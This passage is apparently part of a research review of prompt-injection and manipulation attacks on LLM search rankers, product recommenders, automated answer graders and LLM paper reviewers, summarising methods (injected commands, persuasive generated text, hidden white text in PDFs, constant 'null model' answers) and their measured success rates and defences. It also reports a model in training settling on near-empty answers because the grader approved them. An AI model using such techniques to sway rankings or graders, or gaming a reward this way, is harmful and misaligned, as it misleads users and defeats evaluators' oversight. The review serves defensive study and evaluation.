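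Random passages with an inserted query almost never got high scores from language models that graded one passage at a time. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B score passages from 0 to 3. GPT-4o never gave these passages a 2 or higher, however many copies of the query they contained. Llama-3.1-8B did so in at most about 2% of cases when the query came at the start.

Tamber and Lin then did the reverse and put unrelated sentences into relevant passages. When one such sentence came at the start, GPT-4o gave 53% of passages the full score of 3 and 98% a score of at least 2. Tamber and Lin treat this as a serious weakness, because an advertisement or false claim could reach searchers inside a useful passage. But a high relevance score may be correct, because GPT-4o was asked only to judge relevance, and a passage that answers the question still does so after someone adds a stray sentence.

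The rerankers made a clearer mistake. They sometimes ranked a passage first after an unrelated sentence was added to its end, even though the original was still in the collection. This happened 17% of the time with monoT5's base version and 14% with RankT5, another reranker built on T5. The larger monoT5 made this mistake in only 1% of cases, but it was more easily fooled than the base version when Tamber and Lin put a query into a string of random words. They found no consistent benefit from model size.

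Queries inserted into unrelated passages were usually more effective against rerankers at the start, while the commands tested by Yin and colleagues usually worked better at the end. An operator therefore can't defend against both by distrusting only one part of an item.

More carefully written additions can also change how language models rank documents. *Led to Mislead* (2026) tested a method that adds on-topic sentences containing no commands. In one test against a language-model reranker, 89% of attacks succeeded, but only 19% of the documents reached the top ten. The reranker resisted the attacks better than older encoder-based models did. These additions are a greater problem for detection than for ranking quality because they are on topic and resemble ordinary editing.

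### Newer models

The studies by Qian, Yin, Parry and Tamber and their colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact success rates shouldn't be applied to products in use in late 2026. Developers have since trained models to resist commands in untrusted text, with uneven results. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested models as paper reviewers and found that injected text raised the scores of low-rated papers in 9.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 76% with Gemini-3-Flash. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents, found that attacks succeeded in 26% of cases against GPT-5, 13% against GPT-5.4 and 8% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Neither study tested search ranking, but both suggest that newer or more capable models are not consistently safer or more vulnerable.

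Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of ranking on newer models, reported in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours, and saved the web pages the models used. They then edited one page to promote a chosen business and gave the model the set again. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 techniques and could see the resulting rank after each attempt.

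The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 runs with unedited pages. In the four experiments that used all 23 techniques, the success rate was 61% for Haiku 4.5 and 26% for Sonnet 5. The models worked from different sets of pages, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The remaining trials used only techniques that had already done well, so the overall rate of 50% is higher than an untested technique would achieve.

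Commands in a page's visible text worked far less well against Sonnet 5 than plain claims about the business's ranking. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise, commands produced an average rise of 0.04 and claims produced 0.92. For Haiku 4.5, the averages were 0.38 and 1.00. If this holds more widely, training models to ignore commands won't solve the harder problem of false claims, which look like the evidence a ranker is supposed to use.

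Repeated attempts also mattered. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt, and none of those successes with the full set of techniques involved Sonnet 5. When Caville and colleagues replayed the successful edits in new sessions, the business kept first place 94% of the time with Haiku 4.5 and 58% with Sonnet 5. But the edited page was always among the model's sources, so the results don't show how often a live search would retrieve it.

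## Experiments on product recommenders and whole search pipelines

Most researchers studying attacks on product recommenders assume, as Caville and colleagues did, that the altered text has already reached the model. They can then work with a catalogue of ten products, but they skip the stage where a shop's search engine discards nearly everything the shop sells. Researchers began including that stage in their attack experiments only in 2026.

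### The first experiments, in 2024

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama 2 a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. A machine priced at $199 almost never appeared in the answers, and one at $89 usually came second. They used the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that would move each machine to the top. The resulting strings were mostly gibberish but usually put the machine first in 200 runs with the catalogue in a fixed order.

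The effect was weaker when Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the catalogue. The string for the $199 machine then improved the machine's rank in about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. The string for the $89 machine hurt that machine's rank about as often as it helped. New strings made with shuffled catalogues worked more reliably. Later studies call this method STS, for "strategic text sequence". Kumar and Lakkaraju did not try it on a live service.

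Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used real product pages from manufacturers' websites, with eight products in each of 50 categories. For the lowest-ranked product in each category, a second language model wrote text to inject, checked the resulting rank and tried again, a method called tree of attacks with pruning (TAP). On average, the products closed 58% of the gap to first place with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 83% with GPT-4 Turbo and 96% with Llama 3 70B. Without injected text, GPT-4 Turbo's rankings had depended far more on product names than on page content, so a model can evidently follow a command in a page even if it otherwise makes little use of that page.

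Pfrommer and colleagues also tested a commercial system, Perplexity's Sonar Large Online, which is a model with web access. They put altered pages on their own server and included the addresses in the request, so the system didn't have to find the pages. The text they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo raised products by almost three places on average. They saw similar behaviour in Perplexity's public search tool but couldn't measure it systematically.

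Nestaas and colleagues ran most of their tests on live services. They published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website, then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to compare some of these products with real ones. Injected text raised the rate at which Copilot recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm stayed at 57.9%, since Copilot could recommend more than one product. When both cameras were fictitious and neither page carried an injection, Copilot always recommended both. Adding an injection to one page made Copilot recommend the other camera much less often.

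The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so Nestaas and colleagues named their website in the request. In one test, they instead used two real pages of their research group, both of which ranked in the top five results for the group's web address. They added a note to one page claiming it was the only reliable source on the group's work. Copilot and Perplexity then often left out the group's main website, although it was the first result in a conventional search.

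In another test, an injection on one page was meant to promote a news outlet described on a different page. This worked at most 25% of the time on Copilot, compared with 95% to 100% for injections that promoted their own page. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that carried the injection, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

The tests also reproduced the two-seller dilemma with four competing products. Each seller gained by injecting, but when all of them did so, Copilot and Perplexity recommended their products less often than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained injections. Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the companies in March 2024. Microsoft has since added protections to Bing, so the Copilot figures describe an earlier version of the system.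 Journalists and other researchers have run newer trials on live services.

### Recommenders that learn from past behaviour

Besides shopping assistants, which answer requests, many shops use recommenders that need no request and predict what a customer will like from earlier purchases and ratings. The traditional way to manipulate these recommenders is a *shilling attack*, in which a seller corrupts the data they learn from by creating fake users who rate a product highly. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes such attacks as effective but costly, because they require many fake profiles.

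Recommenders built on language models rely much more on titles and descriptions, which sellers write. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these recommenders on Amazon data for beauty products, toys and sports goods. They changed a few words in the titles of a tenth of the items and did not change the training data. With a recommender called Recformer, the most effective edits raised the share of users who had a given beauty product in their top 50 recommendations from 0.46% to 2.8%. For toys and sports goods, the share rose about fivefold. Overall recommendation quality hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only that would probably miss the attack.

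Fake ratings had almost no effect on the same recommender. The best of four shilling methods raised exposure for sports goods from 0.289% to 0.299%, while edited titles raised it to 1.07%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to Recformer's reliance on text. A recommender that gave more weight to purchases would presumably be less vulnerable to edited titles and more so to fake customers. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes an attack that combines rewritten titles with invented purchase histories.

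Simpler changes to the title were much less effective. Adding words such as "best" and "amazing" lowered exposure or left it unchanged, and asking ChatGPT for a more attractive title raised it by between 4% and 27%. The most effective edits took 84 to 104 queries per item, each returning the recommender's numerical score. Shops don't normally show sellers those scores, so an ordinary seller probably couldn't achieve the fivefold increase. Other researchers have tested changes to descriptions. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) tested rewritten descriptions that raise a product's rank for all users. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) changed at most about a tenth of a film's description to promote or demote it.

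### Later attacks, and how far to trust their numbers

Software can easily detect the gibberish strings from the coffee-machine experiment. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) also used a model's weights to calculate the injected text, but penalised unnatural wording and obvious sales phrases. They tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using lists of eight or ten products. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the target product's average rank was 1.5, compared with 3.5 for STS and 4.0 for TAP. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, StealthRank had the best average rank in five, tied with TAP in one and did worse than TAP in two.

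In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. They collected Amazon's top ten search results for each of 3,000 products in 15 categories, then tried to promote the last product in each list. Their method, CORE, uses a language model to write extra text for the listing, in the style of either reasoned buying advice or a customer review. The product never reached the top three without this text, but with the more effective style it reached the top three 87% of the time and first place 80% of the time.

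CORE can work without giving the model a command. A made-up review is closer to data injection, except that shoppers can read it too. As in most of the earlier work, the researchers gave the ten results directly to the models, so Amazon's search engine never ranked the altered text.

These success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 items under the same conditions. The score is 0 if an item doesn't move and 1 if it rises from last place to first. The researchers retested texts that StealthRank's own software had produced and evaluated, and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.05. In a list of ten, that means an average gain of about half a place instead of about two places.

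The two set-ups differed in prompt format, product layout, the wording of the request and how they handled product order. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But a result this sensitive to the test's software is weak evidence of how well an attack would work in a shop whose prompt the seller has never seen.

On the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, the three attacks that used its weights scored about 0.03 or less. Ordinary rewriting by a model with no access to the ranker scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in its six best styles. TAP scored 0.18 and brought 24% of items to first place. It could query the ranker with the test prompt, whereas the weight-based attacks had been optimised for other prompts. An attacker with both the weights and the exact prompt might do much better, but this comparison doesn't include that case.

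### Putting altered listings through the whole pipeline

None of these tests included a retriever, but Yin and colleagues included one in the shopping pipeline from the camping-stove example. They started from 1,294 Amazon queries, each with at least 40 products that people had graded for relevance. They drew 200 queries for a retriever based on word matching and 200 for one that compares texts as lists of numbers, with 55 in both sets. For each query, they altered the product that the reranker had originally placed tenth and, in a separate run, the one placed sixth. Only the top five products go on to the final model, so neither could have been recommended without an attack.

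They tried seven published attacks. One was a fixed command from Qian and colleagues' work on search rankers. TAP and the two styles of CORE had a language model write the text and refine it using the target model's output. STS, StealthRank and RAF (from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, 2025) used the target model's weights.

A *frozen-context test* keeps the list of candidates fixed and puts the altered listing in the original's place. Earlier studies gave this list straight to the final model. Yin and colleagues did this too, but their main comparison used a version in which the model first reranked the fixed list. In the *end-to-end test*, they put the altered listing back in the catalogue and ran the whole search again, so the listing was among the ten candidates only if the search selected it.

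The table shows the results for products originally ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers. The first column of figures gives the percentage of altered listings that the retriever still placed in its top ten. The other columns give the percentage of trials in which the product was among the three recommended.

| Attack | Survived retrieval | Fixed list, final model only | Fixed list, with reranking | End to end |
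|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 59.3 | 11.0 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| CORE, advice style | 94.8 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| CORE, review style | 92.3 | 30.2 | 55.0 | 46.8 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 77.5 | 56.8 | 40.3 |
| StealthRank | 76.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| STS | 71.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 79.9 | 21.9 | 30.0 | 22.7 |

About a fifth of the altered listings failed at retrieval, which depends only on how well a listing matches the query. A general-purpose command has little to do with the shopper's request, so it makes the listing a poorer match, and the fixed command had the lowest survival rate of the seven attacks. Text in CORE's advice style discusses the product in terms of the request, so most of those listings matched well enough to stay. This was the only effective attack that did better in the full pipeline than in reranking a fixed list.

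Honest rewriting can also make a page harder to find. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes another end-to-end test, SAGEO Arena, with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting the body of a page to suit AI search reduced its presence in the top 20 retrieved results by about 9%, in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and its citations in the final answer by 6%. The survey concludes that the same rewrite can help a page once it reaches the model but still harm its visibility overall.

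### How much narrower the threat is

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work and that the real threat is narrower. Their figures support this for only some of the attacks.

TAP is the clearest evidence that the earlier stages of a pipeline can weaken an attack. It succeeded 78% of the time when the final model received the list directly, but 40% of the time when run through the whole pipeline. Most of the altered listings got through retrieval, but the reranker often placed them below fifth, so they never reached the final model.

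The fixed command's success rate fell from 44% to 15%, but the 44% comes from the version of the test that included reranking. When the final model received the fixed list directly, as in earlier studies of recommendation, the command succeeded only 11% of the time. Qian and colleagues designed the command for rerankers, and it works mainly on them. The drop is therefore a good reason to discount experiments that rerank a fixed set of passages, but it doesn't show that earlier tests of shopping assistants were too pessimistic.

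Testing CORE on the final model alone made the attack look weaker than it was. Its two styles succeeded about 30% of the time in that test, but 47% and 54% of the time end to end, because the reranker promoted the altered listings. Jin and colleagues had reported 87% for a place in the top three, also with the last of ten products and no separate reranker. Most of the difference between 87% and 54% must therefore come from the choice of models, data and prompts rather than from retrieval, since the rate was already down to about 30% without retrieval.

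The three weight-based attacks succeeded in about 2% of trials or fewer in every version of the test, including the one that gave the altered listing straight to the final model, so the pipeline doesn't explain their failure. This agrees with the low scores in *GEO-Bench*, and the likely reason is again that the attacks don't carry over well to a new prompt.

The starting rank also made a large difference. For products first ranked sixth, the average success rate was about 33%, both when reranking a fixed list and end to end. The success rate of CORE's advice style rose from 56% with the fixed list to 70% end to end, while that of the fixed command fell from 45% to 29%. A seller whose product just misses the cut has a much better chance of success than one at the bottom of the list, and probably also has more to gain from cheating.

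The retrieval losses also depend on the cut-off of ten candidates. A service that reranks 100 would lose fewer altered listings during retrieval, though each would compete with more listings in the reranking. A real shop may still be harder to manipulate, because it can use the sales figures and ratings that this pipeline left out.

A command pasted into a listing seems to be a weaker threat to a complete shopping pipeline than the ranking experiments suggest, but this conclusion doesn't extend to relevant, persuasive text written by a language model. Such text brought a product with no prior chance of recommendation into the top three about half the time, and Yin and colleagues found that it worked about as well on irrelevant products as on relevant ones.

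### The same text can help or hurt

Yin and colleagues ran the whole pipeline only on Qwen3-8B, which is a serious limitation because models can respond to the same injected text in opposite ways. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave seven models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranked list of recommendations. Four documents were about one little-known brand, and one of those, a blog review, contained an injected command.

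| Model | In the top two, no injection | In the top two, command injected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |

Three newer GPT models, including GPT-5.4, also recommended the brand more often after the injection. The Claude models never refused to answer or reported a problem, but Sonnet and Opus ranked other brands higher.

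The models may have ignored the altered review or penalized the whole brand for it. To find out which, Paeng replaced the review with one of a different brand, leaving three documents about the original. Opus then put the original brand in its top two 28% of the time, compared with 8% when the command was present. For Opus, an injected review was worse for the brand than no review. Sonnet's rate was 8% in both cases, as expected if it had only disregarded the altered review. With 50 trials per condition, the experiment could easily miss smaller effects.

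Paeng attributes the penalty to safety training, but the experiment compared finished models from different companies, so it can't separate the effect of that training from their many other differences. The penalty did not apply to persuasion. Exaggerated claims with no command raised the brand's rate from 26% to 70% with Sonnet and from 54% to 66% with Opus. Caville and colleagues saw much the same with Sonnet 5.

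A penalty for injected commands discourages sellers from using them, but it also lets competitors sabotage each other. The altered document was a review, and anyone can publish a review of a rival's earbuds with a command in it. To prevent this, an operator would have to give the document less weight without marking down the product it describes. This experiment also left out retrieval, so the review would first have to rank well enough for the model to receive it.

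### Detecting altered listings

An operator can also screen listings with a *guard*, a separate detector that inspects each item before the main model reads it. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made guards: Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They scored each guard by *F1*, which combines the share of altered listings it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100%.

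On a test set in which half the listings were altered, Prompt Guard scored 96% for the fixed command and 81% for STS, but below 1% for both styles of CORE, the most effective attacks end to end. On the CORE attacks, Qwen3Guard scored 1% and Llama Guard 11%, and more than half of Llama Guard's alarms were false. These low scores aren't very surprising, because CORE's text is favourable buying advice. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are meant to detect harmful content, and Prompt Guard looks for text that tries to override instructions.

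Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on altered and unaltered listings from 104 queries. Its average F1 rose to about 97% on queries it had not seen, and it detected every type of attack. They take this as evidence that the surviving attacks follow simple patterns that a small detector can learn.

That is true of the attacks in the test, but the guard had trained on examples of all seven. The CORE texts also all came from one model, Qwen3-8B, with one template for each style. A seller using a different model and template might produce text quite unlike the guard's training examples. Nimase and colleagues found signs of this problem with another kind of detector, a language model prompted to spot manipulative text. At the same threshold, it flagged 60% of TAP texts written by a Llama model but only 22% of those written by a Qwen model. A better test would leave one attack out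 of the training data and check whether the guard still catches it. It would also let the attacker adapt to the guard, which neither study did.

The fine-tuned guard also raised many false alarms. When one listing in ten was altered, its F1 fell to 81%, and about 29% of its alarms were for honest listings. These figures imply that it caught about 95% of altered listings and wrongly flagged roughly 4% of honest ones, so its accuracy had changed little. F1 fell mainly because there were now nine honest listings for every altered one. If only one listing in a hundred were altered, the same error rates would make about four alarms in five false, and an operator who removed every flagged listing would mostly be punishing honest sellers.

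## Experiments on graders of answers and papers

A seller has to beat other listings, but someone who submits an exam answer or a research paper may only need a high mark. A grader can give that mark based on the submitted text alone, so the submitter needs to influence only the judgment of that text.

### Scores and choices

A grader's prompt often includes a *rubric*, the criteria for each mark. Some graders score one item at a time, and others compare two answers to the same question and name the better one. Ordinary software then extracts the score or choice from the reply.

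Researchers use these graders to compare chatbots, and developers use them to train new models by rewarding the answers a grader approves. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of the graders' security. It cites a 2024 experiment by Raina and colleagues in which adding a short phrase to a text pushed several models towards the top score. The phrases worked less well when the models compared two texts. In a comparison, the same phrase has to make the model answer "first" or "second" depending on the altered text's position, which is harder than making it always give a high score.

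### Plain and elaborate commands

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested five models on four grading tasks, including code review and human preferences between answers. They counted an attack as successful if the score changed by at least two points or the verdict flipped. The simplest attack was a plain command to give a high score. A second put a long string of rare words before the command, and a third wrapped the command in text that looked relevant to the task. The fourth used a search program to improve the text over many rounds, based on the grader's responses.

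The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over the four tasks.

| Grader | Plain command | Rare words, then command | Command in relevant-looking text | Text improved by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

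The rare words made the command less effective against every model. Maloyan and Namiot took the idea from the winning entry in a contest on Kaggle, a data-science website, where entrants wrote essays to make several graders disagree. An author who wants a high mark has a different aim, which may be why the idea didn't carry over. Wrapping the command in relevant-looking text, however, clearly helped against three of the five models.

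The highest rate, 73.8%, probably overstates what an item's author could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot also tested attackers who could alter the grader's instructions, and the rates in the table seem to combine both kinds of attack. When the attacker controlled only the item, the plain command succeeded 42.3% of the time on average and the searched text 53.2%. With access to the instructions, the rates were 58.7% and 68.5%, respectively.

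A change in score also didn't always change the verdict. The searched text changed the verdict in 35.6% of attacks on Gemma-3-4B and 53.7% of attacks on Gemma-3-27B, although the two models had almost the same overall success rate. The smaller model's scores changed easily, but often not by enough to change the verdict.

Maloyan and colleagues measured much smaller effects in a test that included controls. They had two models with 3 billion parameters choose between pairs of chatbot answers, and added text to one answer in each pair. Handwritten commands and appeals flipped only about 5% of verdicts. Random text of the same length as the optimised attacks flipped 1.2% to 1.5%, so some of that 5% may come from adding any text at all. Text optimised with the model's output probabilities flipped 31% to 32%, but shuffled tokens from successful attacks flipped only about 3%, so the order of the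 tokens mattered.

The gap between 5% here and 60% for a plain command on the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B is too large to attribute to the choice of model. The higher figure includes two-point changes in score and, apparently, attacks on the grader's instructions. The commands were also worded differently, and weak wording may partly explain the 5%, since small rankers have followed some commands far more often. Maloyan and colleagues also didn't swap the order of the answers, so any preference the models had for one position could have affected the results.

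Optimised attacks have produced equally inconsistent results. Al Masoud and colleagues say that for one such attack, JudgeDeceiver, its inventors reported average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models. When Maloyan and colleagues tried it on their two models, it succeeded 23% to 24% of the time. They may have tested a weaker version, because they describe it as a universal template, whereas the original method optimises text for the attacker's chosen answer.

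### The wording around the item

One reason for such differences is the *prompt template*, the fixed wording that an operator puts around each item. Al Masoud and colleagues describe RobustJudge, a 2025 benchmark that tested 15 attacks on 12 models. The choice of template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A success rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular template, so an operator who rewrites the template should test the grader again.

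Attacks also worked better on graders of translations than on graders of mathematics or logic. Maloyan and Namiot saw a similar pattern. The attack text they found by search succeeded 69% of the time on one set of human preferences and 52% on code review. A grader can check a calculation for definite errors, so an attack has less room to influence it than when it judges style.

The RobustJudge team also tested a commercial grader from Alibaba. Known attacks failed, but a new combined attack raised the grader's component scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

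### Answers that win without content

Some texts get good marks without answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model compares chatbot answers with reference answers, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench. They wrote the text without using either benchmark's questions.

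The constant text was a prompt injection that imitated the structure of the grader's own prompt, so the grader misidentified the answers it was supposed to compare. A benchmark operator can catch this cheat by checking whether a chatbot gives the same reply to different questions, but that check would miss similar text attached to ordinary answers.

According to Al Masoud and colleagues' summary, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a different failure, in which graders accepted answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. In the worst cases, graders accepted at least 80% of these answers. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.

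Approving a lone colon is better described as a weakness in the grader than as prompt injection, because the colon gives no command and adds no false information. The experimenters traced the weakness to the grader's tendency to solve the problem itself instead of checking the submitted answer, a tendency that was stronger in larger models. An author can exploit the weakness on purpose, but a model in training can also come to exploit it without an attacker, because it learns whatever earns a reward. In one training run, the model settled on near-empty answers because the grader kept approving them.

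The experimenters trained new graders on data in which empty openings counted as wrong answers. For the examples they had found, this brought false acceptances close to zero, and the graders remained about as accurate as GPT-4o. Blocking a list of known phrases would be less effective, because the team could find new ones automatically by searching for similar sentences.

### Papers the model would accept anyway

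Academic conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers give the work to a chatbot, often against the rules. After reports in 2025 that authors had hidden commands in their manuscripts, several teams tested whether the commands work. Most used papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. ICLR reviewers give a rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and 6 is the lowest rating in favour of acceptance.

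Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The review prompt included a warning that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Each model reviewed three versions of every paper: the original, one with a short text that praised it and asked for high scores, and one with a short text that did the opposite. The table shows the percentage of papers that received a rating of 6 or higher from the five models that always gave a valid rating. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

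| Model | No injection | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |

The unfavourable text is the clearest evidence that injection controlled the rating, because it turned nearly universal acceptance into universal rejection, although no author would want that result. The favourable text could help authors but had much less effect, since four of the five models already accepted at least 85% of papers. It changed the recommendation for a large share of papers only with GPT-5-mini.

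Three of the other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, hardly reacted to either text. They also gave invalid ratings, most often a 4, for at least 56% of papers. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate, much as some weak rankers resisted commands they couldn't carry out. A small Mistral model doesn't fit this pattern well. Just 7% of its ratings were invalid, yet the unfavourable text lowered its acceptance rate only from 89% to 42%.

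*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 rejected papers, whose authors have more to gain from an injection. Four researchers each supplied the prompt they would give a chatbot to write a review. The study used all four prompts, which ranged from 130 words to more than 1,000. Before any injection, GPT-4o gave the papers an average score of 7.93 out of 10.

Collu and colleagues then tried five hidden texts that other authors had already put in manuscripts. None had a measurable effect on GPT-4o's scores for two of the papers. This is partly because the scores started high, which left little criticism to suppress. But two texts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves raised GPT-4o's average over all 26 papers to 9.79 and 9.01, so the high starting scores can't be the whole explanation. Collu and colleagues think the five texts failed partly because they contradicted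 the reviewer's request.

There is less evidence on the other three commercial models, which each reviewed only two papers. The two new texts raised the average score of OpenAI's o3 from 6.40 to 9.39 and 8.22, respectively, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7.23 to 7.78 and 8.19. With Claude Sonnet 4, the team tested only a text meant to prevent a review. It worked in all 40 attempts, but this does not show whether an author could have obtained a higher score.

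These starting scores show why an experiment needs a comparison with unaltered papers. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in a paper entitled *ChatGPT*, injected text into 20 ICLR papers and had three chatbots review them. The scores were mostly favourable, but the paper reports scores only for the altered versions. GPT-4o gave rejected papers scores that high with no injection, so the result can't show that the injected text raised the scores.

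### Bias and the reviewer's instructions

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, by number of papers, in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,441 papers from two conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Human ratings averaged 5.70 and the model's averaged 6.86. The model overrated weak papers the most, relative to human reviewers. For ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 on average, its ratings were about 2.5 points higher, but for those rated 7.5 they were slightly lower. Unclear writing made up 24% of the weaknesses listed by human reviewers and 5% of those listed by the model.

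Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, 479 met the threshold that Zhu and colleagues set for acceptance. That figure overstates the model's bias because the threshold, 5, was low enough to include at least 95% of papers accepted for the conference's standard poster sessions. Some rejected papers would probably have met it on their human ratings too. The model may also have seen the papers or their public reviews during training. Zhu and colleagues asked it about this and discarded reviews where it answered yes, but a model's answers about its training data are unreliable.

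A circulating command to write only a positive review raised the average rating by 0.35 points. Moving or repeating the command within the paper made little difference. Text aimed at one part of the review had a larger effect. When asked for the top rating, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, though it had never given one without the request. It also complied in 30% of cases when asked to mention only one weakness. The older GPT-4o-mini complied with these two requests in 57% and 81% of cases, respectively.

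The reviewer's own instructions could matter more than the circulating command. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a sample paper for each possible rating for comparison. They then had it review the ICLR papers again without the samples, and a third time with an instruction to be a very harsh critic.

| Instructions | Papers rated 3 | Papers rated 5 | Papers rated 6 | Papers rated 8 |
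|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sample papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| Without sample papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Harsh critic | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

These percentages imply average ratings of about 6.8 in the main experiment, 7.3 without the sample papers and 5.8 with the harsh critic. Removing the sample papers therefore raised the average more than the circulating command did. Calling for harshness lowered the average, mostly by turning ratings of 8 into ratings of 6, but it hardly changed how many papers passed. The harsh critic still gave 80% of papers a 6 or higher, compared with 82% in the main experiment.

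GPT-5-mini was stricter in Keuper's experiment, giving such ratings to 54% of papers. The difference may come from Keuper's warning about the acceptance rate, but the papers also differed. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many highly rated papers, and about half of their ICLR sample had been accepted.

### From a higher score to an accepted paper

If a chatbot's rating alone decided acceptance, most of the favourable injections would have been unnecessary, because raising a rating from 8 to 10 doesn't change a recommendation to accept. The increase can still matter when several people review a paper. Suppose three human reviewers each give a 5 and a fourth copies a chatbot's rating. The average is 5.75 if that rating is an 8 and 6.25 if it is a 10, so the injection could lift the paper over a cut-off of 6. At ICLR, an area chair (a senior reviewer) makes the final decision after reading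 the reviews, so the effect of a single enthusiastic review is less certain than this calculation suggests.

An area chair might not notice anything odd in a review altered by an injection. In Keuper's experiment, injection barely changed the models' summaries of the papers, even when it reversed the rating. Zhu and colleagues found that the circulating command left the topics of the listed strengths and weaknesses almost unchanged. A rating that doesn't match the criticisms could be a warning sign, but human reviewers are inconsistent too.

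Injection was unnecessary because models already graded papers generously, but they may not always do so. If developers train models to judge papers more strictly, or reviewers write better prompts, authors will have more to gain from injected text. Newer models won't necessarily resist it, as Gemini-3-Flash's results in the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tests showed.

### Whether hidden text reaches the grader

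Software usually has to convert a PDF into text before a model can review it. Keuper added the injected text after this step, so the acceptance rates apply only if hidden words survive the conversion. In a separate test, white text and tiny text both reached ChatGPT and survived two common conversion methods. Neither reached Google's Gemini chat service or survived when the converter worked from images of the pages.

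Collu and colleagues hid their text in actual PDFs and got a different result for Gemini. Its output confirmed that a hidden word was in the file, and the injected texts changed its scores. The two teams placed the text differently, and Google may have changed how the service handles files. Either way, a chatbot's resistance can depend on file-handling software that the company can replace without changing the model.

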